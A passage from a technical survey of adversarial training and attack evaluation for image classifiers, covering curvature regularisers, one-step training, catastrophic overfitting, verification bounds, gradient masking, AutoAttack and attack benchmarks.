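CURE, the regulariser from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' paper on curvature, drops the gradient term and penalises only curvature. It adds ‖g(x + hv) − g(x)‖² to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, x is the original image, and h is a short distance along the FGSM direction v. This term does not penalise a large gradient if the gradient is the same at both points.

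Local linearity regularisation (LLR), which Chongli Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, controls both. Let γ be the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere in the budget. Then the worst-case loss is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖ + γ, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of g. LLR penalises γ and the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts at the perturbation where the gap is largest. The bound holds if γ is correct, but finding γ requires another maximisation, which LLR approximates with several PGD steps.

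Both methods have been hard to reproduce. CURE's published accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 is 41.4% for a wide network, and LLR's is 54.2%. Ma and colleagues could not match CURE's figures with either the published code or their own, and they cite another group that could not reproduce LLR's.

### SCORPIO

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts keep the attack but run it on the quadratic model. Their method, SCORPIO, uses the Frank–Wolfe solver, which needs no projection:

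1. Start at the edge of the budget, with v pointing along the gradient.
2. Compute the slope of the quadratic model at v, which is g + Hv.
3. Find the allowed perturbation s that goes furthest along this slope. For an ℓ2 budget, s is the slope scaled to length ε. For ℓ∞, it is ε times the slope's signs.
4. Replace v with (1 − γ)v + γs, where γ is 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third, and go back to step 2.

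A weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so v always stays within the budget. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.707, one round moves v to (0.42, 0.57) and raises Q from 1.93 to 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.00.

SCORPIO estimates Hv as (g(x + hv) − g(x))/h and reuses g(x) in every round, so N rounds take N + 1 forward-backward passes. With one round, it needs two passes, one fewer than three-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it reached 65.97% robust accuracy, compared with 62.81% for three-step PGD training. Accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 89.42% compared with 87.62%.

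The quadratic model may explain little of SCORPIO's performance. If h is 1, the g(x) terms cancel and the slope g + Hv becomes g(x + v), the gradient of the real loss at the perturbed image. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts set h to 1.15 for these runs, so the slope combines about 87% of the real gradient at a point slightly beyond the budget with 13% of the gradient at the original image. In effect, SCORPIO takes two long steps on the real loss. This also explains how it can work on ReLU networks, whose exact Hessian contains no information about kinks.

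SCORPIO regularises the ordinary loss L(x) by adding r times the rise in loss, L(x + v) − L(x). When r is near 1, the L(x) terms almost cancel, so SCORPIO is nearly the same as adversarial training with an attack that needs less computation.

With three rounds, SCORPIO came close to ten-step PGD training, while the penalties on derivatives did much worse. The attacked accuracies are under a ten-step margin attack:

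| Training | Clean, ℓ2 model | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | Clean, ℓ∞ model | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 89.2 | 32.2 | 82.5 | 7.1 |
| CURE | 88.3 | 53.7 | 81.1 | 22.4 |
| SCORPIO, 3 rounds | 88.7 | 66.8 | 82.7 | 48.7 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 89.0 | 68.8 | 81.7 | 49.9 |

The two extra rounds gained little under ℓ2, since one round already gave 66.35% under the same attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also checked for gradient masking with SimBA, an attack that uses only the model's outputs. It found a stronger perturbation than PGD on 12 of 1,000 images for SCORPIO and on 29 for the PGD-trained network. They did not run AutoAttack, the attack that revealed SOAR's weakness.

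### FAST-BAT

Most adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights. FAST-BAT, which Yihua Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes into account that the perturbation would change too. Starting from a perturbation z, with g the gradient at x + z, it maximises

gᵀ(δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

within an ℓ∞ budget. The loss is linear here and the penalty is quadratic, so each pixel has its own small problem. The exact answer is z + g/λ, clipped pixel by pixel.

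With z = 0, g = (0.4, 2), λ = 20 and a budget of 0.03, g/λ is (0.02, 0.1) and δ is (0.02, 0.03). If a weight update changed g slightly, the first pixel of δ would change by 1/20 as much, while the second would stay at the limit of 0.03. FAST-BAT includes this response in the weight gradient. FGSM has no such response, because the sign of a gradient entry doesn't change unless the entry crosses zero.

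By Danskin's theorem, the response would make no difference at an exact maximiser. It matters here because a one-step attack usually stops short of the maximum, so changing δ still changes the loss. Including the response requires an extra product with second derivatives at each update.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works well for several epochs (passes through the training data). Then accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. Eric Wong and colleagues identified this failure in 2020, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting.

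Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained with FGSM steps of 8/255, on steps of different lengths. It still resisted steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. When the steps went in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The network had lowered its loss where the training perturbations landed but left a hump of high loss between those points and the original input. They call this "epsilon overfitting". PGD finds the hump because it takes shorter steps.

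Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, describe when one step should be enough. A worst-case perturbation that uses up an ℓ2 budget points along the gradient at the perturbed image, so it satisfies δ = F(δ), where

F(δ) = ε · g(x + δ)/‖g(x + δ)‖

A one-step attack computes F(0), and a multi-step attack can apply F repeatedly. They state that the repetition converges if

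K = 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖

is below 1, so the budget times the curvature must be less than half the gradient's length. In the two-pixel example this holds for budgets below about 0.37.

Their inequality compares F(δ) only with F(0), which is not enough to prove convergence. The condition is nevertheless right if ‖H‖ stands for the largest curvature anywhere in the budget. The gradient's length then never falls below ‖g‖ − ε‖H‖, and each application of F multiplies the distance between two perturbations by at most

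ε‖H‖/(‖g‖ − ε‖H‖)

This factor is below 1 exactly when K is below 1. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since the repetition also converges in the two-pixel example at a budget of 0.707, where K is 1.9.

The account is less complete as an explanation of the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari observed that the gradient grows at the onset, which by itself would lower K, so the curvature would have to grow even faster. They also found that training collapsed under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but not under an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. But an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the ℓ2 budget, so the difference may come from the length of the step as much as from the norm.

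Their remedy is to train with an ℓp norm between the two. With p at 32 or above, training still collapsed eventually, while lower values prevented the collapse but gave less robustness. They adapt p to the gradient, using (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² to measure how many pixels it effectively involves, and lower p when it involves fewer. For g = (2, −1, 0.5), the measure is 2.3 out of 3. An ℓ∞ step, by contrast, moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient.

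### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues change the step length when they detect warning signs of the collapse. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between the input gradients before and after the perturbation. In one run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

The training method SORA adds two kinds of randomness to the quadratic step-length rule described earlier: a random start and, for each pixel, a random step length between zero and the chosen maximum. The perturbed image only has to stay within the valid pixel range, so a random start of up to ε followed by a step of up to 2ε can move a pixel by three times the budget.

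With one set of hyperparameters for all datasets, the accuracies in per cent at 8/255 were:

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

(N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the step and does not clip the result to the budget. AAER penalises perturbed images whose loss is lower than the original's.)

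The advantage is large on PathMNIST, where both competing methods collapsed, and small on ImageNet-100. Both competing methods used a single configuration, the best from earlier work. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings on PathMNIST but found none that worked there without significantly reducing performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Their explanation focuses on variety in the perturbations, but the tests on PathMNIST suggest that step length matters more. Removing the random lengths lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.2 points. Clamping the step size lowered it by 11.5 points, and removing the quadratic rule lowered it by the 28 points already mentioned.

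### An upper bound in the logits

The bounds so far depend on the curvature of the loss with respect to pixels, which is unknown and, for ReLU networks, misleading. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) uses the curvature with respect to the logits instead. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the logits for any network, and its curvature never exceeds a fixed constant.

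Along a unit vector v, this curvature is again the probability-weighted variance of v's entries. The largest and smallest entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is at most ½. If a perturbation changes the logits by a vector Δ, it follows that

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (p − y)ᵀΔ + ¼‖Δ‖²

where p contains the probabilities for the original image and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The vector p − y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so it needs no backpropagation.

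For the image with logits 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, the loss is 0.05. If a perturbation changes the logits to 5, 6 and 1, the loss rises to 1.32 and the bound is 2.24. The bound also penalises harmless changes. If the logits move to 9, 2 and 1, the loss falls almost to zero, but the bound is still 1.86. Training on the bound therefore discourages changes to the logits in any direction.

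This is an upper bound on the loss at one perturbed image generated by an existing one-step attack. It does not bound the worst-case loss, since the attack may have missed a much worse perturbation, but it can smooth the network around the images the attack finds.

You and Lee report that adding the bound to existing fast methods significantly improves robustness and produces models with flatter loss surfaces. Because the bound overestimates the loss, its gradients tend to be too large late in training. One version of their method therefore starts with the bound alone and steadily shifts the weight to the ordinary adversarial loss.

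### What one-step training achieves

Papers on fast training use different networks, schedules and data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained the same ResNet-18 with each. A selection of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs at the usual budget:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
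|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 117 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35 | 44.33 | 116 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 32 |
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 33 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 32.46 | 49 |

NuAT penalises differences between a batch's outputs before and after the attack, and LIET removes label information during training. GradAlign penalises the angle between gradients at nearby points, and ELLE penalises departures from a linear loss.

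The best one-step method comes within 0.4 points of PGD training and takes 42% of the time. Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they surpass only the version without weight averaging. The one-step methods all average the weights over the course of training, which adds six points when applied to PGD training.

FGSM can reach 37.28% despite being prone to collapse because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which comes from before any collapse. ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points across three runs suggests that one run failed completely.

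### When a good attack gives a bad training step

The earlier error bound for inexact attacks relied on a penalty large enough to leave a single maximiser. Without such a penalty, a point where gradient ascent stops can be useless for training. Suppose the loss is θδ² for δ between −1 and 1, with the weight θ at 1. The worst case is δ = 1 or −1, with a loss of 1, and lowering θ would reduce it. But an attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there because the slope is zero. The gradient with respect to θ is δ² = 0, so training stops as well. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns of such zero gradients and stresses that the theory requires at least one global maximiser.

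Even training on a global maximiser may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers this loss if the gradient is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is false when several perturbations tie for the highest loss.

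Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives the loss θδ as a counterexample, again with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1 and the trainer lowers θ. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to |θ|.

In that example θ was already at its best value, but the same can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose that perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, and that their losses have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) with respect to two weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step against A's gradient lowers the loss under A by 0.05 and raises it under B by 0.03. B is now the worst case, so the worst-case loss has risen by 0.03. A smaller learning rate makes this increase smaller but does not eliminate it.

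*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example. Latorre and colleagues instead collect several adversarial examples for each update and look for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the best direction, which is the one with the smallest length, here (1, 0). A step in the opposite direction with the same learning rate lowers both losses by 0.01.

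Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties are common. Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. If A's loss were 0.01 higher than B's, a step against A's gradient would still raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate above about 0.003.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method was more stable than PGD and made networks robust faster early in training. These results held for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using batch statistics. With ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The corollary is therefore flawed, but nobody has shown that the flaw harms the training of the networks people usually use.

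Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, find trouble even in a linear model, where the inner maximisation has an exact formula. For logistic regression with labels of ±1 under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁))

They prove that for any budget and any number of training steps, some dataset keeps the loss above a fixed positive value for that many steps. On such data, the loss also increases infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss falls steadily after an initial phase. The difference is probably due to the kink in ‖w‖₁ wherever a weight is zero. At that point, every perturbation of the corresponding feature has the same effect on the loss, and a constant step size can keep moving the weight back and forth across zero. For any fixed dataset that a linear model can separate robustly,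 the loss still eventually approaches zero, at a rate of roughly 1/t after t steps.

### Maximising the wrong loss

Even an accurate solution of the inner maximisation can also maximise the wrong function. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it in training makes sense, but raising an upper bound does not necessarily cause an error. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes a misclassification.

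Cevher therefore gives the attacker and the trainer different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin of each wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks, this training avoided robust overfitting, the gradual decline in test robustness late in ordinary PGD training. However, it requires nine attacks per image instead of the one used in PGD training, so it adds to the computation that the fast methods try to reduce.

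## How close attacks come to the true worst case

Training can work with a rough inner maximisation, but evaluation is less forgiving, because every error that the attack misses counts in the model's favour. How good an attack looks also depends on the measure. Papers use at least five:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Loss reached | The loss at the perturbed image |
| Success rate at a budget | The share of correctly classified images on which the attack causes an error within ε |
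| Smallest perturbation found | The size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, usually as a median over images |
| Distance from stationarity | The further gain that the gradient at the perturbed image promises within the budget |
| Gap to a proven bound | The difference between the attack's result and a limit that no attack can pass |

These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the loss is still low, so it ranks low by loss but high by perturbation size. Loss, success rate and perturbation size only compare attacks with each other, so finding out what all the attacks miss requires a proof.

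### Bounds from both sides

Any allowed perturbation gives a loss that the worst case must at least equal. An attack therefore bounds the worst-case loss from below, and it bounds the smallest harmful perturbation from above. Verification proves statements about every allowed perturbation at once, so it supplies the opposite bounds:

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ proven limit on the loss

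proven safe size ≤ smallest harmful size ≤ size found by an attack

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, closed the gap completely for some networks. They rewrote a ReLU network as linear constraints plus variables that may only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 2 for every allowed perturbation. Its output y then satisfies

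y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2a, y ≤ z + 1 − a, with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, which are the two pieces of the ReLU. The solver's computation goes into searching over the values of a. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem easy, but the constraints then allow incorrect outputs. For example, at z = 0 they permit any y up to 2/3, although the true output is 0. A verifier that uses this relaxation is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a safe image.

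Only the ReLUs whose input can change sign within the budget need such a variable. In one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs needed one, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In a PGD-trained network of the same design, 546 needed one, and verification took 136 seconds.

The following results are for four MNIST networks of that design, each trained for its own budget by minimising a proven bound. Errors are percentages of the test set. The last column, worked out from the others, leaves out the images that the network gets wrong without any attack:

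| Budget | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 57% |

PGD underestimates the error rate by only 0.27 points at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.4 it misses more than two fifths of the vulnerable images. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is far more likely to fail when an image's smallest harmful perturbation is close to the budget. These networks may not be typical, since training them on a proven bound also shapes their gradients. But PGD also missed errors on a PGD-trained MNIST network, where it found an error rate of 9.03% and the true rate was 9.74%.

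### A penalty attack against the proven minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of check on Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack, using an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they used a complete verifier, Reluplex, to check whether a smaller perturbation than the attack's would also produce that label. They halved the remaining interval until it was shorter than 0.001.

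| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean size, attack | Mean size, true minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack is close to optimal on average. But for the ordinary network, the searches that finished were the easier ones, as the attack's mean perturbation size of 0.063 over all 90 shows. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues traced these cases to local minima. Gradient descent reached the true minimum after a small initial step towards it, but random initial steps hardly helped.

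That last finding also weakens Mądry and colleagues' argument for PGD, which they based on runs from many random starts. Such runs can all reach nearly the same loss even when a better solution exists.

The same experiment offers rare proof that adversarial training made a network more robust, rather than just making the attack less effective. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks under ℓ∞, the true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

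For larger networks, only incomplete verifiers are fast enough, and the lower bounds they prove are far below the upper bounds that attacks find. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest harmful perturbation that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the size proven safe. Most of this gap probably comes from the verifier. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best proven size under ℓ∞ was less than half of the true minimum on their small networks, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack was about 12% off the true minimum on another network.

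Penalty methods can also help with verification. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, gave each pixel its own limit and looked for the largest box around an image in which the label provably stays the same. They used an augmented Lagrangian to maximise the box's volume while keeping the proven lower bound on the correct logit above the upper bound on every other logit. The constraint includes a small safety margin because even a slight violation would void the guarantee. The resulting boxes had a larger volume than boxes with equal sides.

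### Stationary is not the same as worst

Without a verifier, an attacker can at least check whether the solver has finished. The length of the gradient is no use for this, because at a maximum on the edge of the budget the loss is usually still rising outwards. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that takes the budget into account. For an ℓ∞ budget it is

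c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ

where g is the gradient at x + δ. The term ε‖g‖₁ is the gain that FGSM would predict from this gradient, and gᵀδ is the current perturbation's share of it. With g = (2, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and δ = (0.1, −0.1, −0.05), the measure is 0.35 − 0.275 = 0.075. All of it comes from the third pixel, which has moved the wrong way.

The measure is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel sits at the limit that its gradient points to. For a concave loss, it is also an upper bound on the loss still missing, because a concave function lies below its linear approximation. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Take a one-pixel image with loss δ² − 0.5δ and a budget of 1. The measure is zero at three points:

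| δ | Slope | Loss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.06 | the minimum |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | a local maximum |
| −1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | the worst case |

Gradient ascent from any starting point above 0.25 ends at δ = 1 with a perfect score and a third of the possible loss.

The measure is still informative in practice. Wang and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD and sorted the perturbed images into 20 groups by c. Groups with a lower c had a higher average loss and a lower accuracy, in a nearly linear relation. When they tracked 20 individual images, c fell towards zero for each, but the loss settled at widely different values, so one cannot tell from the loss alone whether a run has converged.

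They also found that training does not always benefit from converged attacks. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. They therefore designed a schedule that stops PGD on each image once c falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero during training.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when errors exist within the budget but the gradients do not lead to them. A weak solver then gives the same results as it would on a robust model. The simplest cause, seen in defensive distillation, is very large logits, which make the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient.

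The stationarity measure does not detect gradient masking. It never exceeds 2ε‖g‖₁, so when masking makes the gradient g nearly zero, an attack that has not moved looks fully converged.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried this rescaling on a published defence. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

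They designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to discover such problems one defence at a time. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with the scaled margin, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes.
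- Square Attack, a random search without gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein retested 49 models from recent papers. The robust accuracy fell below the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. Four CIFAR-10 examples show why the attacks need each other. Figures are accuracies in per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scaled margin | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
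|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon's group, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao's group, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang's group, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Mądry's network shows the usual pattern, in which the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and the random search is clearly weaker. On Xiao's network, the random search beats all three, which is a strong sign that the gradients are misleading. Pang's network keeps 89.5% accuracy under one loss and 0% under another. SOAR shows a milder form of this dependence on the loss, as its accuracy collapses under the scaled margin.

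On average, changing the loss reduced accuracy more than changing the solver. Over the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the scaled margin. APGD lowered these to 54.00% and 48.53%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

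### AttackBench

New attacks usually win in the papers that introduce them. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, therefore ran 20 attacks under one set of rules. Many have several versions in public software libraries, which brought the total to 102 implementations. The test models were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, both defended and undefended. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, although its counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.)

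Each attack may use 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. The benchmark wraps the model to count the passes, stops the attack when they run out, and keeps the best perturbation found by then. Within this limit, a penalty attack has to complete its whole search for a weight, and a fixed-budget attack has to search for the smallest perturbation budget at which it succeeds.

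The score uses the curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack pushes the curve down, so the area A under it shrinks. For comparison, the benchmark constructs an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any implementation found. The score is

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best)

where A_best is the area for the ideal attack and A₀ is the area if no attack ever worked. All areas stop at the budget where the ideal attack has broken every image.

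Suppose the ideal attack needs sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 on four images, while the attack under test needs 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The areas are measured up to 0.6, the largest size the ideal attack needs, so A₀ = 0.6. A_best is the ideal attack's average size, 0.3. A is the tested attack's average size after 0.9 is cut to 0.6, which gives 0.35. The score is (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − A_best) = 0.25/0.3, or 83%. One unusually robust image can inflate the score. If the last image needed 3.0 from the ideal attack and 4.5 from the other, the score would rise to 98%, although nothing changed on the first three. Attacks with nearly equal scores close to 100% can therefore still differ meaningfully in strength.

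These are the CIFAR-10 scores of the best attack of each kind, averaged over the five models:

| Norm | Best penalty attack | Score | Best attack with a budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD | 90.9 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 91.7 | DDN and APGD (tied) | 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | APGD, aimed at several classes | 97.6 |

Penalty attacks with adaptive weights thus score close to methods that adapt the norm, except under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ gap nearly disappeared on ImageNet, where PDPGD scored 98.2 and APGD scored 99.2. For ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, the specialised attack σ-zero scored 98.4, compared with 85.3 for FMN and 39.3 for PDPGD. Attacks that search for a fixed weight did worse. EAD scored 70 for ℓ1, and the ℓ∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 62.5, which put it among the five worst.

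The software often mattered more than the algorithm. APGD for ℓ1 scored 90.9 in the original code but about 26 in another library. That library restarts the attack five times by default, so it runs out of passes before trying small budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, a version of APGD that used the scaled margin by default scored 95.9, while one that used cross-entropy scored 36.2.

### Minimum-norm ensembles

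In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues studied how to combine attacks, a question AttackBench leaves open. They built ensembles greedily, at each stage giving more queries (forward or backward passes) to the attack that most raised the combined score per additional query. An attack that mostly repeats what the others have found gets no queries, however strong it is alone. They used 17 defended models to allocate the queries and tested the result on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

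The largest ensembles use 12,000 queries per image, divided as follows (totals added up from the published allocation):

| Norm | Penalty attacks (ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD) | APGDmin | FMN | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,200 | – | 300 | 8,500 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,000 | 300 | – |
| ℓ2 | 9,100 | 2,900 | 0 | – |
| ℓ∞ | 3,500 | 7,500 | 1,000 | – |

Penalty attacks account for three quarters of the ℓ2 queries. DDN, which shared first place for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, was available but received none of them. Under ℓ∞, only the largest ensemble includes penalty attacks.

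The next table compares these ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The last column gives the average change in robust accuracy, where a negative number means that the ensemble found more errors:

| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard budget | Change at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
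| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. An ensemble with 4,000 queries was at least as good as AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 models, and AutoAttack had used more than 4,000 queries on seven of them. The biggest gains, however, came on ImageNet models where AutoAttack had used fewer than 4,000. On one of these, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and to 15.5% with 12,000.

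The two scores are closer for ℓ∞. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and interpolated linearly between the results. On nine of the 13 models, the scores differ by less than 0.4 points, and the interpolation could account for some of that difference.

A suggested shortcut for comparing defences is to reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new model's curve. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust. The established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it too.

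The frontier has the same limitation, since it contains only what the tested attacks found. All of these attacks follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack's random search remains useful for such defences.

### An attack that improves under a tighter limit

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) showed, without using a verifier, that an attack fell short of the true worst case. The paper kept the usual ℓ1 budget but also capped the change to each colour value of each pixel. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap was already allowed without it, so the cap can never make the true worst case worse for the model.

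For a vision transformer on ImageNet, APGD's success rate was 63.50% without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack missed errors within its budget on at least 15% of the images. More computation reduces this kind of failure, but the capped attack still succeeded more often on a ResNet-50 when both attacks were given five runs instead of one. The extra runs raised the success rate from 88.71% to 92.43% without a cap and from 92.71% to 94.43% with a cap of 64/255.

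ℓ1 attacks rarely need large changes to single values. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended model, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate, with a median of 97%. The median largest change to a single value fell by 80%. The uncapped attack can be a weak reference, however. For the transformer, the selected cap of 4/255 preserved 106% of the uncapped success rate, but the resulting success rate of 67.25% was only 85% of the best result at any cap. Results varied more for adversarially trained models, and for some of them APGD lost too much success under every cap.

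Shirian and colleagues also ran the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, without a cap, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 98.5% of them, compared with 96.2% for APGD and 95.7% for FMN.

No single attack is now strongest under every norm. APGD and its variants are strongest for ℓ∞, and σ-zero is strongest for ℓ0. For ℓ2, DDN and APGD do best alone on CIFAR-10, but the best ensemble relies mainly on the penalty attacks PDGD and ALMA. For ℓ1, PDPGD and APGD perform similarly, and combinations beat both. These rankings may change, since Scionis and colleagues did not include the conjugate-gradient attacks ACG and ReACG in their pool of attacks.

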